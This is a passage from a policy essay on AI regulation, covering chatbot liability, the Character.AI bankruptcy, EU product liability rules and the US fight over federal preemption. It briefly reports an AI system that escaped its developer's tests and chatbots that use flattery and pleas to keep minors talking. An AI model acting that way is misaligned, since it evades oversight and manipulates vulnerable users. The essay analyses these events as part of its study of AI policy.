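Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, lawyers' fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. By contrast, only the state attorney general can enforce California's law on frontier models, both versions of Colorado's law on automated decisions, and New York's law on companion chatbots, which has been in force since November 2025.

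The right to sue helps most when many people suffer a modest injury. If a company skipped the required reminder for 100,000 minors, and each could prove an injury and one violation, it would owe $100 million at the minimum of $1,000 each. But each would first have to prove that the missing reminder caused the injury, so causation is a problem here too. In a death case, the minimum is irrelevant, and the law is more useful for its specific duties, which a jury can compare with what the company did.

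The protections for minors are fairly weak. A teenager who chats for two hours before school and two hours after may never see a reminder. The law also does little about a chatbot's affection, flattery or pleas not to leave, which keep a conversation going, though each is often harmless on its own.

Because these requirements apply only when a company *knows* a user is a minor, it has a reason not to find out. Another California law, AB 1043, should reduce this problem from January 2027. It will require operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age range to app developers, who will then count as knowing it. The age range will still be wrong if a child or parent enters a false age.

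Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to a complete ban, and his concern was reasonable, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce a harmful reply. However, the bill would have made companies responsible for showing that their products are safe, as California does for driverless cars.

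California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still dispute causation or argue that someone else shares the blame.

### Federal questions and state lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. Such an inquiry can compel answers but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It is still useful because a family can get a company's internal documents only after suing it, and a settlement may keep those documents secret.

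Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to Jones, the state's attorney general alleges that the company did not get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, used what minors told its chatbots to improve its model, and concealed this. A state does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death to win this kind of case.

AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026) notes that several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law, passed in 2026, also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors talking, which SB 243 does not restrict. Colorado's attorney general is writing rules for a chatbot law alongside rules for automated decisions.

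### Did liability deter Character.AI?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bid for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, was just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court must approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

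Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's fall from $1 billion to about $52 million. The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Computing alone cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show other companies that harming users destroyed Character.AI, or that avoiding lawsuits would have saved it.

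Deterrence also depends on who still has money at stake when someone sues. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its technology and rehired the founders and several key employees. People who had designed the app had left, and later managers, staff and investors bore most of the loss. This is why claims against founders and business partners matter, and Garcia made both. Google can pay for almost any harm a court would attribute to it, so its possible liability may be a stronger deterrent than the collapse of Character.AI.

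Anyone still suing Character.AI faces a long process:

1. The bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue enforcing its consumer laws, but cannot simply collect money.
2. An injured person files a claim with the bankruptcy court. If the company disputes its size, another court may have to decide.
3. Lenders with a claim on particular assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself.
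4. Injured people share what remains with ordinary creditors, such as suppliers, in proportion to what each is owed.

In a wrongful-death case, a family can usually seek funeral costs, lost financial support and, in many states, compensation for grief. A jury may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. But if the company had $15 million left to pay $60 million of ordinary claims, a family with a $4 million award would receive $1 million.

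Character.AI has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Disney's $20 million payment brings the total to $44.7 million. Creditors as a group will therefore probably not recover everything they are owed, and the total debt may grow as more people file claims. Insurance or claims against other defendants could help some families. This is Shavell's problem of the company that cannot pay, though the harm here was far smaller than the disasters in his examples.

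The buyer is unlikely to owe past victims anything. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which is normal in bankruptcy because buyers would otherwise pay less or stay away. The new owner will still have to obey SB 243 for as long as it runs the app in California, because the law binds whoever operates the product.

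### The sale of users' chats

Character.AI's most sensitive asset is what people told its chatbots. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million are registered to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in November. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had offered $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder had been a registered company for one day when Character.AI chose it, and that the proposed agreement did not limit how the bidder could use or resell the data.

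The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge made it name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs later won the auction with its higher bid. Character.AI says the buyer plans to run the platform, not to trade in data, and that no accounts or data of under-18 users will be transferred.

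That is an improvement, but it may not cover everyone the states want to protect. They object to selling any chat that a user wrote as a minor, and some of those users don't have under-18 accounts, such as a 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 15 or a child who gave a false age.

Removing the chats does not remove what the models learned from them. Jones reports that the states have also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cite two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy algorithms built with data they should not have used, including one in 2022 about a weight-loss app for children. Destroying the models would lower the platform's value and leave less for creditors, who may include injured users. Because bankruptcy law gives the company a reason to maximise the price, the states had to intervene to protect users who were not owed money.

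### European rules on liability for software

The EU planned two laws to help people sue over harm from AI, but dropped one of them. The dropped law was an AI liability directive for claims based on fault, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

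The other law, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and online software. A substantial update can count as a new product, which would bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

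The claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the link.
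- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or the link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

Compensation covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without an upper limit. It does not cover discrimination or loss of privacy alone.

A European version of Garcia's case would therefore avoid the dispute about whether an app is a product. But a similar dispute could arise because, according to the directive's preamble, information such as the contents of e-books is not a product. A company could argue that a harmful reply is information, and a family could answer that the defect is in the software that produced it. Courts have not yet settled this question for chatbots.

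European claims may also be worth less. Most European countries do not award punitive damages, and a family that loses often has to pay some of the other side's legal costs. Each country's own law still governs the fault-based claims that the withdrawn proposal would have helped. If a company goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did, the directive lets member states compensate its victims from a special fund but does not require them to create one.

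## The fight over federal law and state law in the United States

States and cities wrote most of the American AI rules described so far, but Congress could override many of them with one statute. Since 2025, the Trump administration and many AI companies have been asking Congress for *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress had not agreed by early December 2026, so the state laws still stand.

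### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

Under the US Constitution, the federal law that overrides state law consists of the Constitution itself, statutes passed by Congress, and treaties. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can change how they use the powers Congress has given them, but a state law that contradicts it remains valid.

A federal statute can displace state law in three ways. Congress can include a clause that expressly displaces it. A court can find that the two laws conflict, for instance because nobody could obey both, or that federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for the states. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and did not mention state law, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive, because a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both laws. The wording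 of an express clause can therefore determine whether state laws that are compatible with the federal statute survive.

A president can try to stop a state law indirectly. A federal agency can issue a regulation that displaces state law, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The Justice Department can also argue in court that the Constitution forbids the state law, usually because it burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

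Congress can also influence state law by attaching conditions to federal grants, as it did in 1984 to make states raise the drinking age to 21. A president generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except those that made AI easier to use. It would have blocked New York City's bias audit requirement and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination without creating federal rules to replace them.

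Republican Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funding so that it would qualify for a budget bill. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once defeat was certain. But the vote showed that few senators wanted to defend a ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them.

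Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that this attempt also failed and that Senate majority leader John Thune described both sides as "kind of dug in".

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes its main instructions:

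1. The attorney general must create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome".
2. The Commerce Department must list the state laws it considers a problem.
3. Agencies may restrict broadband money and other grants to states with such laws.

The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

The task force began work on 9 January 2026. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) describes joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado as its first visible action. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of challenging a state's AI law in court or withholding money. The Colorado case is an exception to the claim about court challenges, although xAI started that lawsuit.

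Outside Colorado, the order had little visible effect. State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI law almost unanimously.

The threat to funding may still deter states, even if a court would eventually reject it. Suppose a state expects $100 million in broadband money and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing it. Its expected loss is $10 million, more than 200 times what Colorado budgeted for its attorney general's first year of work on the new AI law. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal the order. His office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* lists only Democrats as cosponsors, so the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

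### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, called a *floor*, or a maximum that they may not, called a *ceiling*. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require higher pay. Federal approval of high-risk medical devices works more like a ceiling, because patients generally cannot use state law to argue that an approved device should have been safer.

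The table shows the deadline a developer would face for reporting an incident in two imaginary states.

| | State A requires a report in 72 hours | State B requires a report in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Federal floor of 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Single federal rule of 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Moratorium without a federal rule | No deadline | No deadline |

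A single federal rule sets both the minimum and the maximum protection that people receive in every state. It gives people more protection than they had in states with weaker laws and less in states with stricter ones. The 2025 moratorium would have left both groups without protection from either state or federal rules, so someone could consistently oppose the moratorium and support a single federal rule.

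### The two House bills

On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal duties. The 269-page draft also covered topics such as AI education and layoffs. On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dealt only with frontier models.

The table follows the Future of Privacy Forum and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) for the June draft, and the bill's text and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office for the July bill.

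| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of all frontier developers | Report on each new model; report serious incidents | The same |
| Further duties of large developers | Safety framework; outside review every six months | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly outside audit |
| Duties of the very largest | No separate tier | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |
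| Who enforces it | Federal and state attorneys general | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Effect on state law | No state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | No state duties on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk; no end date |

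Both proposals borrow heavily from California's law on frontier models, and the July bill repairs several of its weaknesses. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising very little. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, a definition that would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's tests that same week.

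A developer counts as large under the bill if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. This definition covers well-funded start-ups with few customers, which California's revenue test misses. The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The standard that verifiers would apply could let companies skip precautions that are worth their cost. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company in Section 1 gains $200 million by releasing a month early, but raises the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 to 2 per cent. If the model is worth $10 billion to society, its benefits outweigh its expected harm of $1 billion, so an early release could pass. Yet waiting would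 prevent $500 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. A better test would be whether each available precaution is worth its cost.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, also objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections cover violations of its own law, so preempting that law could leave employees worse off.

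### What the states would lose

The June draft would have displaced more state law than its wording suggests. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, confirmed that the draft would preempt California's requirement to summarise training data and part of a law on marking AI-generated content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not neatly separate AI development from use. A rule about how a company offers a chatbot would probably survive, but one that required retraining the chatbot might not.

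The July bill preserves states' general laws, their rules on how organisations use AI, and their laws protecting minors. California could therefore continue its nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI, and the companion chatbot laws would mostly remain in force. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases.

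The proposal's preemption clause covers a narrower subject but is permanent. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin up to a year after enactment, but the preemption clause has no such delay. Large developers might therefore have no legal duty to publish a framework for most of that year. Congress could fix this by starting preemption on the day the federal duties apply.

The clause also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. Trahan's summary makes clear that the clause targets the three existing frontier laws, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Because the clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, a state could perhaps still set a safety standard for models but not require an outsider to check whether a company met it, which would be the reverse of what experience in California recommends.

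The bill's definition of incident reporting also extends beyond frontier models. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which, read literally, includes a Waymo crash. A court would probably allow California to keep requiring crash reports, because the bill lets states regulate how companies deploy AI, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt.

The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later step. In September, Trahan and the Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The sponsors have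 only until early January, when this Congress ends and any bill that has not passed must start again.

### The Senate's alternatives

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a stricter approach in July. His Secure AI Development Act would require the most advanced models to undergo secure testing before deployment (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes this as mandatory government testing. Under Trump's June order, testing is voluntary. Warner's bill would keep incident reporting voluntary, whereas California requires it and the FRONTIER Act would too. The two bills would complement each other, since Warner's is stronger on testing and the FRONTIER Act is stronger on incident reporting.

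Warner and Schatz also have a narrower bill with the Republican John Curtis that would require clear labels on AI-generated content and disclosure when people are talking to a chatbot (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). Such labels address deception but not the problem of a model that escapes from a test.

Semafor reports growing support behind the scenes for a third Senate proposal, from Cruz, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If it covered only those risks, it would leave out the cyberattacks that caused alarm in 2026. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before the public could read it.

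### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. The largest political committee on their side, Leading the Future, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The committee wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million.

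On the other side, Public First, a network that supports AI safeguards, set out to raise at least $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Public First co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is also president of ARI. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* traces ARI's funding to donors concerned with AI safety, some linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good.

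By these figures, Leading the Future and Meta together had nearly four times the $50 million that Public First hoped for. The best-known donor supporting safety rules is also a leading AI developer, with its own interest in the rules.

The rival groups Leading the Future and Public First were both willing to spend on races in either party. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First's early advertisements supported two Republicans, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

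The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. Those against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a company that supplies software to immigration authorities. Voters who rejected him over that job expressed no opinion about safety frameworks, so the result of such a race is poor evidence of what voters want from AI law. Even a committee that loses a race can achieve its aim if other legislators see what happened to Bores and decide not to sponsor a bill.

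The November elections do not seem to have produced the Congress that Leading the Future's donors wanted. Ten days later, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, complained on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress had an appetite for "heavy-handed AI regulation". The president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a compromise that includes some preemption of state law is more likely than a strict law without it.

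### Who asked for what

The companies' requests are a test of Stigler's theory of capture, and they show that the AI industry does not want one thing.

| Company | What it asked for | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2025, federal relief from state AI laws; in August 2026, a stronger California law | Fewer separate duties; rivals sharing the cost of closer monitoring |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A light national framework | Cheaper compliance for the companies it invests in |
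| Meta | State officials friendly to AI | Fewer state rules on its products |
| Anthropic | No long moratorium; compulsory testing and a power to block dangerous models | Rivals having to adopt practices it already follows |

The FRONTIER Act does not appear designed to keep out newcomers, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, and officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Regulatory capture is more likely to happen through the licensed verifiers, because the very largest developers may be so few that a verifier depends on two or three clients for its income. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and asks for a yearly report on that independence, which is sensible but may not be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its list of principles that government should do the checking at first, because no independent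 private market for it exists yet.

Industry influence is easier to see in the laws that did not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. This pattern could reflect regulatory capture or cautious legislators copying practices they knew to be feasible, and the evidence does not fully distinguish between them.

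The industry's power has clear limits, however, and the record suggests that companies can delay and dilute rules much more easily than they can write them. Companies and the White House failed to get preemption through Congress in July 2025 and again that December. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the bipartisan draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups in June 2026. The Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

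Public opinion firmly favours more caution. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. That poll did not ask about trade-offs, but a 2025 Gallup poll did, and 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

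Neither question settles who should make the rules. In a late 2025 YouGov survey that addressed preemption more directly, voters opposed it by about three to one. The Institute for Family Studies, which commissioned the survey, was campaigning against preemption, and probably few respondents had a settled view on such a technical subject. Still, most voters seem to want Congress to pass strong rules and to leave state laws in place. If Congress has passed neither strong rules nor preemption, voters have at least the second of these.

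### One rule or fifty

The first argument for a single national rule is cost. If ten states each required a separate $2 million annual audit of the same model, the developer would pay $20 million a year for roughly the same findings. That money would do more good if the company spent it on security.

A second argument is that one state's rules affect people who cannot vote there. A developer will not usually train a separate model for California, so California's choices also affect users in Texas. If a state made a useful model too expensive to release, people everywhere would lose it.

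Expertise is probably the best argument for federal regulation. Judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires scarce specialists and sometimes classified information, which the federal government has and most states do not. The June draft would have given the federal centre that evaluates AI models a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Colorado, by comparison, expected its new law to require 0.4 of a full-time position.

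The cost argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier developers. A cost of $20 million is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company taking in $68 billion a year, and one framework can already satisfy all three state laws. Differences between state laws are much harder on a small company that sells hiring software. The FRONTIER Act would help frontier developers, which need relief least, but not these small companies, because it leaves rules on uses such as hiring to the states.

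States have also acted while Congress has not. California's frontier law was in force six months before the FRONTIER Act existed, and the bill copies much of it. Illinois added audits, and the bill includes those too. Colorado tried a broad duty to prevent discrimination and repealed it without affecting anyone in the other 49 states. If Congress had imposed that duty nationwide, correcting it would have been far harder. Carson argues in Roll Call that a federal ceiling would stop states from dealing with harms that nobody has noticed yet.

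The best arrangement is probably a strong federal law on catastrophic risk that replaces duplicate state paperwork once the federal duties apply, and otherwise leaves states free to go further. The Institute for Law & AI, which takes a similar position, opposed the June draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal powers. Limiting the preemption to three years, as the June draft did, would improve the Act further, because Congress would have to show that the federal rules worked before it renewed the ban on state rules.

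### When the government objects to a company's limits

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted more caution than the government did, which is the reverse of the assumption behind all these proposals. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

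Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

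The government can reasonably argue that the use of military force is a public question, which companies should not settle by themselves. This was the democratic case for regulation in Section 1. An army also needs to know that a supplier will not switch off a system during an operation. But the Pentagon could have met both concerns by buying from someone else. By branding Anthropic a security risk, it went further. Anthropic can now lose business with other military contractors, and the Pentagon has warned its rivals not to ask for similar limits.

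A company's promise of restraint therefore holds only while the company is willing to lose a very powerful customer. The new federal bills would not change that. The FRONTIER Act restricts the government's power to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but it does not protect a developer that refuses to allow a particular use of its model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".
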